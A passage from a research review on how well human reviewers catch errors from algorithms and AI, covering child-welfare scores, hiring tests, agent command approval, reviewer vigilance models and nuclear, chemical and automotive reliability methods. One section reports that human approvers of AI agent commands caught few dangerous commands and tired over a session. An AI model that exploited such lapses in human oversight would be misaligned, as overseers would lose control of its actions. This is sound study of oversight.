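Workers investigated about the same number of families as before, but more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who were in better health. They didn't investigate high-scoring children any more often, so they were not simply following the algorithm. Grimon and Mills analysed the meeting notes and suggest that, with the score, workers didn't have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed.

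A second trial, in which workers responded quite differently, found benefits. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. These reports are a weaker measure than injuries because they depend on someone noticing the family and calling. In Colorado, they did not change significantly.

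Both trials compare workers who had a score with workers who didn't, so they show that giving workers an algorithm's score can help. Neither trial randomly assigned cases to an algorithm alone. Grimon and Mills used statistical models to estimate the results if decisions had followed the score alone, and concluded that workers with the score would have done better. That seems likely for a score that ignores the current allegation. A child with no history could get a low score even if the caller described clear sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate.

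### Overriding a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found that managers at 15 companies made worse hiring decisions when they used their discretion. They were hiring for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

The main measure of success was how long recruits stayed, because turnover was expensive. Recruits received several weeks of paid training, and half left within about 100 days. When a workplace introduced the test, its new recruits stayed about 26% longer.

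The researchers then measured how often each manager overrode the ratings. Suppose a manager has ten green applicants, ten yellow ones and five jobs, and hires four greens and one yellow. The manager chose the yellow applicant over six greens, which counts as six exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have produced 50 exceptions, the maximum, so the exception rate is 12%. The average rate was 22%.

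Recruits stayed 6–7% less time for each standard deviation increase in their manager's exception rate. The test also raised the length of stay by about 26% at a workplace with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

A manager might have good reasons to hire a yellow applicant, such as an impressive interview. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by comparing applicants who were passed over and hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with reds hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. At the companies that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers.

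The companies did not assign managers at random. The records also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green applicant had declined would wrongly appear to have overridden the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with more than enough green applicants, which makes declined offers a less likely explanation.

The findings suggest these managers made too many exceptions, but not that a ban on exceptions would be best. Some managers may have had useful information, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that losing all discretion could demoralise them. The managers also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had less chance to learn from their mistakes.

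### Who bears the errors that remain?

Two forms of review can leave the same number of errors but harm different people. In Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 1,339 Greek teachers each saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Half the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the mark, and the other half read that an AI had.

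When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. The average error was 14% larger with the AI label, or 22% larger after adjustment for differences between teachers, with an interval of about 8% to 36%. When the suggested mark was too generous, the AI label made no significant difference.

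The AI label therefore mattered only for students who deserved a better mark. Marks that were too generous still had a larger average remaining error, at 1.8 to 1.9 points, than marks that were too low.

The errors should have been easy to correct, because teachers had a list showing which of the student's five answers were right and could work out the fair mark from it. Even so, about half of the three-point error remained on average.

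Teachers rated the supposed AI as less able than the supposed colleague in both versions. This doesn't fit well with Goulas and colleagues' suggestion that teachers accepted harsh marks from an AI because they thought it was competent.

Reviewers may also fail to notice that an algorithm treats one group worse than another. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, and found that they were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. Discrimination can be hard to spot in a single case, because each rejection may look reasonable until someone compares it with the system's decisions on other applicants.

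An algorithm can also reduce unfairness in human decisions. In the Colorado trial, workers without the score investigated low-risk Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-risk children. With the score, the rates were similar. Only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

### How often do people approve an AI agent's actions?

People now approve the actions of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

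Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes part of the problem to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. But a high approval rate alone doesn't show that review fails. If an agent asks to run 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and the user rejects 30, the approval rate is 97% whether the user caught all ten dangerous commands or none. Anthropic says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

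If we know how often the agent's commands are dangerous, we can calculate from the approval rate the largest share of dangerous commands that users could be catching. Users who reject 3% of requests could catch every dangerous command if 3% of commands are dangerous. If 10% are dangerous, those users can catch at most 30% of the dangerous commands.

A direct test of human review requires commands that researchers know to be dangerous. Hyrax, a company that wrote about Anthropic's results, reports that human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These results are much stronger evidence of poor review than the 97% figure. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

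Human review therefore reduced the number of dangerous commands that went through by a factor of about 1.2, while the automated checker reduced it by a factor of about 9. These factors don't account for false alarms, so a checker that blocked every command would get a perfect score. Anthropic says automatic review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though it has a commercial interest in agents that can work longer without interruption.

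Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve individual commands by reflex. The two rejection rates can't establish that, since a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else, and may have little reason to reject a command that only lists the files in a folder.

### Does required oversight legitimise flawed algorithms?

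Many laws and policies, including the EU's AI Act, rely on people to oversee algorithms. Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, examined 41 such policies in a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. A requirement for human review may therefore do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency and the company that sold the algorithm avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

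Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. He doesn't conclude that the algorithm should decide alone.

Defenders of discretion reply that people sometimes provide protection. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* acknowledges that human review doesn't always improve decisions, but argues that the freedom to contradict the algorithm limited the damage from the software fault. Grimon and Mills estimate that letting workers decide which children to investigate was better than requiring them to investigate every child with a high score. Another defence is that a person can pursue aims that the algorithm's designers left out, as the Virginia judges did.

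These replies are persuasive against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all, because call workers and social workers had information that the algorithm lacked or could check its inputs against the original records. The replies are a weaker argument for requiring human review in general, because many reviewers have neither advantage. Extra information may not be enough either, since the hiring managers could interview applicants and still seem to have overridden the test too often.

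The replies also don't answer Green's concern about legitimacy. An agency could cite the Colorado trial to justify using a different algorithm with hurried staff who see only its score. Green's proposal would require the agency to test its own arrangement first. But such tests are slow and may be inconclusive. The Colorado trial took 17 months and thousands of children to produce a borderline result, and a small agency may never handle enough cases to produce even a borderline one.

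## Why does the same safeguard work better in some conditions than in others?

An agency that can't test its own reviewers has to use a catch rate measured elsewhere, which may not apply to its own conditions. People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, and they seem to search less when they have less time. Long use of an AI may also weaken their skills, though the evidence conflicts. Some models predict that even a sensible reviewer will catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, but researchers have barely tested this on people.

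### Rare errors

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues showed that people doing visual searches miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers later found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Both groups search for very rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

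*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes two likely reasons people miss rare errors: they stop searching sooner, and they become less willing to report that they have found something. Demanding more evidence when errors are rare can be sensible because it also reduces false alarms, whereas stopping early only saves time. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention instead.

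Adding more people doesn't necessarily reduce errors. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images for an AI system missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of images contained one, and combining their answers did not lower the miss rate. If three people each independently miss 55% of targets, their majority vote misses 57%. Flagging an image when any one of them spots a target would miss only 17%, but it would raise more false alarms.

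Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one raised detection. That remedy, short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right, also increased false alarms.

Most of these experiments vary how often a target appears, not how often an AI is wrong. Experiments with simulated AI support in mammography come closer to testing the effect of AI errors. In those experiments, strong warnings that the software could fail led people to miss fewer cancers when cancers were common, but not when they were rare.

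*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment that varied the reliability of an automated system. People detected more of the system's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task manually.

The most relevant test is Dell'Acqua's field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each recruiter reviewed 44 CVs and judged the candidates' mathematical ability, for which there were objective test scores. Recruiters were randomly assigned a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and they knew which they had. Those with a better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs and were less accurate than those with a weaker one.

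Experienced recruiters drove this result. They improved on the weaker AI's advice, but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was better, probably because they overrode advice they should have accepted. Experience may therefore lead people both to catch more of an AI's errors and to override more of its correct advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a similar problem in earlier research, where people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but not as much as they should have.

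Rarity and difficulty are hard to separate outside an experiment. In the face-recognition study from the first section, detection fell at the strictest setting, where false matches were rarer and the faces in them probably looked more alike.

### Workload and time pressure

Some of the best evidence on time pressure comes from patent examiners who weren't reviewing AI output. When examiners are promoted and get fewer hours for each application, they search less and approve more applications, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. *Flow-by-Flow* cites this finding as evidence that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time.

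Having other work to do may have the same effect as a shorter deadline. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. A visible failure could prompt them to look more closely and find hidden defects, but the effect didn't always last. Participants often ran tests and inspected the code without producing the evidence that would have exposed the defect, so more time would have helped only if they had used it for the right check. They were about equally confident on every task, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

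Attention can fade even without a deadline. In the test of Claude Code described earlier, people stopped a much smaller share of dangerous commands late in a session than at the start.

### Reviewer ability

People also differ in how well they do the underlying task. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study in which David Dobolyi and colleagues gave a standard face-recognition test to nearly 4,000 people and compared human judgements with those of six face-recognition systems. People with higher scores were much more likely to judge similarities between faces as the systems did.

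Dobolyi argues that organisations should measure how good each reviewer is, just as they test the software. That seems right, but the study measured people's agreement with the systems, not how often they caught the systems' errors. The people who are best at recognising faces may agree with the software because both are usually correct. They may also find the same pairs of faces confusing, and would then catch fewer of its errors than you would expect from their overall accuracy.

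Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who decide how much effort to spend verifying an AI's output, and find that a tiny difference in ability can lead to very different behaviour. One worker may check carefully while a slightly less able colleague decides that checking isn't worth the effort. A team's average catch rate would then be a poor guide to how many errors any one member catches.

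### Do people lose the skill to check?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who use AI for a long time get less practice at the thinking that oversight requires. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy.

Budzyń and colleagues studied only colonoscopies done without AI, by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help find polyps. Sánchez reports that the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with an interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

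*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises several objections from critics. The most serious is that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, which could produce a fall in detection with no loss of skill. The researchers also didn't report how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, and neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

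A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used an AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before.

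Both results may be right. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their trial also does not rule out a real loss, because the interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five percentage points. The less experienced group had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a decline.

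Most reviewers use the AI continuously, so their conditions are closer to the Polish ones. But neither study measured how often endoscopists found polyps that the AI had missed, so neither can show an effect on the catch rate.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) models how much work people would have to do themselves to keep their skill. In its basic version, people lose skill when they leave a case to the AI, and gain it only when they work a case themselves and the AI fails on it. If the gain and loss per case are equal, they must work 67% of cases themselves when the AI fails half the time, and 91% when it fails 10% of the time. But if they learn just as much from checking a correct answer, they must work 50% of cases themselves, however good the AI is.

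### How long should a reviewer check?

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who decides how long to check each draft from an AI. If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

d = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

where κ is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error. With κ = 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%, so each extra minute finds fewer than the one before.

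An error that the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair, and one they miss costs c minutes later. Each catch therefore saves c − R minutes. If a share e of drafts contain an error, starting to check saves time only if

e > κ/(c − R)

Suppose κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so a missed error takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI is wrong less often than that, checking it takes more time than it saves.

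Above the threshold, a sensible reviewer checks until another minute would save less than a minute. After V minutes, the share of drafts with an undetected error is e × exp(−V/κ), and the reviewer should stop when

e × exp(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R)

The left side is the share of all drafts that still contain an error after checking. The right side doesn't depend on e, the AI's error rate, so a reviewer who knows e leaves errors in 0.85% of drafts whether the AI is wrong in 2% of them or 30%. A better AI saves checking time, but the finished work becomes more accurate only once the AI's error rate drops below 0.85%.

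A reviewer who overrates the AI stops checking too early. The table compares a well-informed reviewer with one who believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it actually does. The values of κ, R and c are the same for both.

| AI error rate | Well-informed: minutes of checking | Well-informed: catch rate | Well-informed: residual error rate | Well-informed: risk-reduction factor | Overrates AI: minutes of checking | Overrates AI: residual error rate |
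|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 97% | 0.85% | 35 | 6.3 | 8.5% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% | 12 | 0.8 | 8.5% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% | 2.4 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.5% |

The well-informed reviewer's risk-reduction factor falls from 35 to 1 as the AI improves, even though the reviewer's ability stays the same. A factor measured with a weak AI would be much too high for a strong one.

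A reviewer who overrates the AI also looks efficient. When the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, the reviewer in the table saves about 12 minutes per draft, but dealing with the extra errors turns that into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Underrating the AI by the same factor wastes only about 7 minutes.

These results depend on the assumption that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate, which might take hundreds of audits to establish, and cares as much about the later consequences of a missed error as about their own time. They also depend on the assumption that each draft has at most one error that matters, repairs always work, and the reviewer never changes a right answer to a wrong one.

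The reviewer also decides in advance how long to check and doesn't stop at the first error. If they did stop there, the share of drafts with an undetected error would no longer be constant. It would be 0.84% when the AI is wrong in 2% of drafts and 0.60% when it is wrong in 30%. The share also varies under other search curves. The prediction about overrating is more robust, since Lijo proves that overrating never leads to more checking or fewer missed errors, whatever the curve.

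The assumption that enough checking will find any error is harder to accept. In many of the experiments described earlier, people missed errors because they couldn't judge the case or the file didn't contain the answer. If 30% of errors were impossible to find, a well-informed reviewer would leave an error in 9.8% of drafts when the AI is wrong in 30% of them, and in 3.8% when it is wrong in 10%. A better AI would therefore make the finished work more accurate after all.

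Lijo tested the model on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs and could look up the nine lines of company accounts behind the figures, one at a time. It was told to count each look-up as 3 minutes of lost time and a missed error as 10 hours. When it knew the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose, but in 96% of its reviews it looked up either none of the lines or all nine.

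In another test, a language model reviewed drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When told that the error rate was 3%, it made no look-ups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs still had wrong figures. None did when it was told the true rate. This supports the prediction about overrating, but only for one model whose instructions stated explicit costs. The prediction of a constant residual error rate remains untested, because a full set of nine look-ups caught every error.

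People may behave differently, particularly if nobody tells them how serious an error would be. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, participants who had read that the AI was 96% accurate were slow to distrust it when it failed, which may be an example of people overrating an AI.

### What does it cost to keep people vigilant?

Employees usually don't bear the full consequences of an error they miss, so an employer has to give them a reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that giving employees that reason becomes more expensive as AI improves, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

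Suppose careful checking takes €1 worth of effort per item and catches half of the AI's errors, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct result. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking changes the result in 5% of them, so the bonus must be at least €20 to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the bonus must be at least €200, and at 0.1% it must be at least €2,000. The employer also pays this bonus on almost every item, because almost every result is correct even without checking.

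An employer might therefore choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert, or stop using reviewers and accept occasional failures. Bastani and Cachon think a better option is to use systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to check for errors.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. If pay is proportional to the number of correct results, then as the AI's error rate falls, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as one divided by that rate. More complex pay schemes can slow this growth, but none based only on accuracy can stop it.

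One proposal is to pay reviewers for finding planted errors instead. If 5% of items contain a planted error and reviewers catch half of them, a €40 bonus for each catch averages €1 per item, however accurate the AI is. That makes the same €1 of effort worthwhile. But reviewers must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, or they will learn to look only for the planted ones.

These results concern workers who respond rationally to pay. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment put in less effort when the AI was better, as the theory predicts. But professionals may also check because they take pride in their work or fear harming someone. The pilots described earlier who felt accountable, for example, made fewer errors. The theory is most convincing for routine work where the reviewer has little at stake.

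### When there is too much to review

Even motivated reviewers can run out of time. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that AI can increase the volume of work faster than organisations can hire people to check it. If reviewers start with twice as much time as they need and the work grows by 30% a year, they run out of time after 2.6 years. Adding reviewers equal to 10% of the original staff each year extends this to 3.9 years. Each further doubling of capacity adds relatively little time, so the paper proposes limiting the work that enters review.

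The argument applies to fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents, lawsuits and scientific papers. A hospital that uses AI for its own patients has a more stable caseload and may be able to keep up. *Flow-by-Flow* describes its capacity limit as an uncalibrated hypothesis, so its dates are illustrations rather than forecasts.

Software can also do some of the checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) gives an example in which software handles 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, which brings the share checked to

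0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

*Flow-by-Flow* objects that someone still has to check an AI verifier. That is a good reason to audit it, but auditing a sample takes much less time than reviewing every output.

Reviewers who are short of time also have to choose between checking fewer items thoroughly and checking more items quickly. On Lijo's search curve, spending ten minutes on half the items catches 43% of all errors, while spending five minutes on every item catches 63%. Quick checks would do worse if reviewers needed several minutes to understand a case before they could spot errors.

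### Tested on people, or only modelled?

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Errors are rare | Tested many times on people searching for rare targets, but mostly without varying how often an AI was wrong |
| The AI is more accurate | Tested on recruiters, who put in less effort, and in older automation experiments |
| Reviewers have less time | Observed among patent examiners, who weren't reviewing AI output |
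| Reviewers differ in ability | Tested for recognising faces, but not for catching the software's errors |
| Reviewers lose skill | Studied in colonoscopy, with conflicting results and no measure of AI errors caught |
| Reviewers overrate the AI | Modelled, and tested on an AI reviewer |
| Residual errors stay constant as the AI improves | Only modelled |
| Vigilance costs more as the AI improves | Modelled, with indirect support from the recruiters |
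| Volume outgrows review capacity | Only modelled |

The missing experiment would give reviewers AI systems with different error rates but errors that are equally hard to spot, then count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct answers they change to wrong ones. At least one system would have to be wrong in 1% of cases or fewer, so reviewers would need to judge thousands of outputs to see enough errors.

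## Where do the fixed risk-reduction factors in models come from?

Most fixed factors for human safeguards come from expert judgement, and some are assumptions without evidence. Nuclear engineers built the first large set of numbers, partly from data on quite different work. Chemical companies and carmakers use rounder numbers and specify when they apply. The AI risk models described here simply assume a figure for human review.

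### Giving human error a number

To estimate the risk of a reactor accident, analysts map the sequences of failures that could cause one and multiply the probabilities along each sequence. Pumps and valves have failure records, but many sequences also depend on whether someone notices an alarm or opens the right valve. Analysts use human reliability analysis to assign probabilities to those steps.

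*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Kelly and Boring, 2009), traces the practice to Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory that studied errors in aircraft weapons systems in the 1950s. An early Sandia report extended a method for reducing errors in factories and noted that there had been little work on estimating how much human error degrades a whole system.

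The best-known result is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the NRC. An analyst using it has to:

1. break the task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch
2. find the closest match for each step in the handbook's tables, which give a base error probability
3. multiply that probability by up to 10 for stress, inexperience and the type of task
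4. adjust it if success or failure on an earlier step affects this one
5. multiply the probabilities along each path to failure, then add up the paths

In one of the course's examples, operators have to restore power to two circuits and then close at least one of two valves. They have a 1% chance of failing on each circuit. They also have a 1% chance of failing to close the first valve and a 50% chance of failing to close the second. The total is

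0.01 + 0.01 + (0.01 × 0.5) = 2.5%

Kelly and Boring also teach SPAR-H, a simpler method derived from THERP. It starts from an error probability of 1% for a diagnosis and 0.1% for an action, then multiplies by factors for eight conditions, including time, stress and training. If a crew has to restore a plant's cooling water with barely enough time (×10), under high stress (×2), in a highly complex situation (×5), the probability of failure is

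0.001 × 10 × 2 × 5 = 10%

So neither method gives people a single fixed reliability. The same action is 100 times more likely to fail here than under normal conditions.

### A second check that depends on the first

THERP also has formulas for two people who tend to miss the same errors. Let p be the probability that the second person would miss an error if they worked independently. If the first person has already missed it, the probability that the second one does too is:

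- p for zero dependence
- (1 + 19p)/20 for low dependence
- (1 + 6p)/7 for moderate dependence
- (1 + p)/2 for high dependence
- 1 for complete dependence

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that these are all versions of one formula, a + (1 − a)p. The weight a is 5% for low dependence, 14.3% for moderate and 50% for high. It can be read as the share of cases in which the second person repeats the first one's mistake. The earlier example of a second checker who accepts a colleague's answer in half of cases is therefore the same as THERP's high dependence.

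The table gives the results for an ordinary second checker and a much better one. The factor is how much adding the second check reduces missed errors, ignoring false alarms.

| Dependence | Second person misses, if p = 10% | Factor | Second person misses, if p = 1% | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 10 | 1% | 100 |
| Low | 14.5% | 6.9 | 6.0% | 17 |
| Moderate | 22.9% | 4.4 | 15.1% | 6.6 |
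| High | 55% | 1.8 | 50.5% | 2.0 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |

Even a perfect second checker can reduce risk by a factor of at most 20 with low dependence, 7 with moderate dependence and 2 with high dependence. With high dependence, making the checker ten times better hardly changes the factor, so the analyst's choice of dependence level can matter more than the checker's skill.

That choice is a judgement, though SPAR-H gives some rules for it. Analysts ask whether the same crew did both tasks, whether the tasks were close together in time and place, and whether anything new prompted the second one. Two tasks done by the same crew, at about the same time and in the same place, count as completely dependent. If a different crew does the second task much later, dependence is low. In a long chain of checkers, analysts must assign at least moderate dependence to the third error in a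 row and at least high dependence to the fourth, so they can't reduce the estimated risk to almost nothing by adding more checkers.

### What the nuclear numbers rest on

When Robert Minogue, the NRC's research director, sent the finished handbook to colleagues in 1984, he warned in *Research Information Letter No. 140* that its error probabilities were "primarily derived data". Some were extrapolated from weapons development, the space programme and oil refining, which were only marginally related to running a reactor. Others were the authors' best judgement. He worried that people would assume the estimates were more precise than they were.

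Swain and Guttmann were also cautious. In the 1980 draft of their *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, they wrote that the probabilities should be good enough to compare designs and procedures within a plant and to make rough comparisons between plants.

The weights for dependence have even less support. Yang and Park found no documented technical basis for the values of 5%, 14.3% and 50%. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for four decades.

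Yang and Park have begun to estimate the weights from a reactor simulator run by student operators. In their eight example pairs of actions, the weight ranges from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's figure for moderate dependence. These early estimates are probably too high. In every example pair, at least one student failed both actions, so the examples exclude pairs in which no student did. The calculation also assumes that a student working independently would fail an action only 0.1% of the time, but students failed the first action in these pairs 6% to 33% of the time. Some of the apparent dependence may just be due to students finding both actions hard.

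The base probabilities have done better in tests. Kelly and Boring say that THERP validates at least as well as any other technique. In a 1997 study, Kirwan and colleagues had 30 assessors use THERP or one of two other methods to estimate error probabilities for 30 tasks with known error rates. Across the three methods, 72% of estimates were within a factor of ten of the true value and 38% within a factor of three. Wrong estimates tended to be too pessimistic.

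An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for separating a one-in-ten error from a one-in-ten-thousand error, but much less useful for judging a reviewer. If an analyst estimates that a reviewer misses 10% of errors, the true value could be anything from 1% to 100%.

The NRC has developed a newer model of dependence based on cognitive science, and has collected error data from plants, simulators and experiments, which may help. But Yang and Park say the field still relies on the THERP equations. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's main problems.

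### Operators who respond to alarms

Chemical and oil companies use a coarser method called layers of protection analysis, or LOPA. Engineers estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply by the probability that each layer of protection fails. Suppose a cooling system fails once every ten years, and an explosion follows only if the operator doesn't respond to an alarm and a relief valve also fails. If the operator fails 10% of the time and the valve 1%, the expected number of explosions per year is

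0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or one every 10,000 years. If the operator actually fails half the time, it is one every 2,000 years.

The method usually works in powers of ten, so operators usually get credit for reducing risk by a factor of 10. In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot (2022) describes this credit as relatively common but asks whether companies do enough to ensure that the response has a 90% chance of success.

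*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others allow a risk-reduction factor of up to 100. One company could therefore assume that an operator and an alarm don't reduce accidents, while another assumes that the same operator and alarm reduce them by 99%. Differences between plants might justify some of this range, but a company's general policy on credit is a convention rather than a measured value.

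*Using Alarms As a Layer of Protection* (2012) says that any layer must be specific, auditable, independent and dependable to receive this credit. For an alarm, this means roughly that it must point to a particular danger, that the company can check it works, that whatever caused the danger can't also disable the alarm, and that the operator can be relied on to respond. The operator must also have enough time to respond. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* presents a tool for testing whether a factor of 10 is justified, based on how long the operator needs to decide and act, and on conditions that affect performance.

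The factor also has to cover equipment failures. If the alarm fails 5% of the time, then for the whole layer to work 90% of the time, the operator must respond correctly to about 95% of the alarms that sound.

The main industry guidance, two books from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, lets companies count a human response as a layer of protection and gives criteria for doing so. But Process Improvement Institute's *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2026) points out that neither book explains how to decide when a human response is the right choice, which leaves the decision to the team analysing the hazard.

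Most reviews of AI output don't meet these conditions. An operator hears an alarm and has a known action to take, while a reviewer usually has to notice a wrong answer without any prompt. The closest equivalent to an alarm is a system that flags doubtful cases, but it has to flag the cases that matter, which the systems in the routing experiments described earlier often failed to do.

### Drivers and pilots

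Carmakers rate how well drivers can cope with a fault. Under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers classify each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily people could avoid the harm. The last rating, controllability, has four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Share of drivers who can usually avoid harm |
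|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% or more |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

The three ratings determine how strict the design requirements are, from level A to level D. For a hazard that could kill someone in a common driving situation, C3 leads to level D, C2 to level C and C1 to level B. Confidence in the driver therefore allows a less demanding design, although the standard doesn't multiply the risk by a number.

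Engineers often choose the class by judgement. They can also test drivers, and the standard's guidance accepts a test as support for C2 if all 20 drivers succeed. That result shows with 95% confidence only that about 85% or more of drivers would succeed. Showing 90% would take 29 drivers with no failures, and showing 99% would take 299. The guidance acknowledges that a test for C1, the strongest claim about drivers, may not be feasible, so that claim is the least likely to have direct evidence.

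Boeing made a wrong assumption of this kind in its safety assessment of the 737 MAX. The aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically, and Boeing assumed that if it activated by mistake, pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. Partly because of this, Boeing rated the failure as "major" in normal flight, two categories below "catastrophic". Under US guidance, a major failure can occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours, while a catastrophic one must be rarer than about once in a billion. The assumption about pilots therefore helped raise the permitted failure rate by a factor of roughly 10,000.

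Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption in a simulator, but had reproduced only the movement that MCAS would cause. It hadn't simulated the sensor failure, which also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The accident crews faced all of these at once and didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

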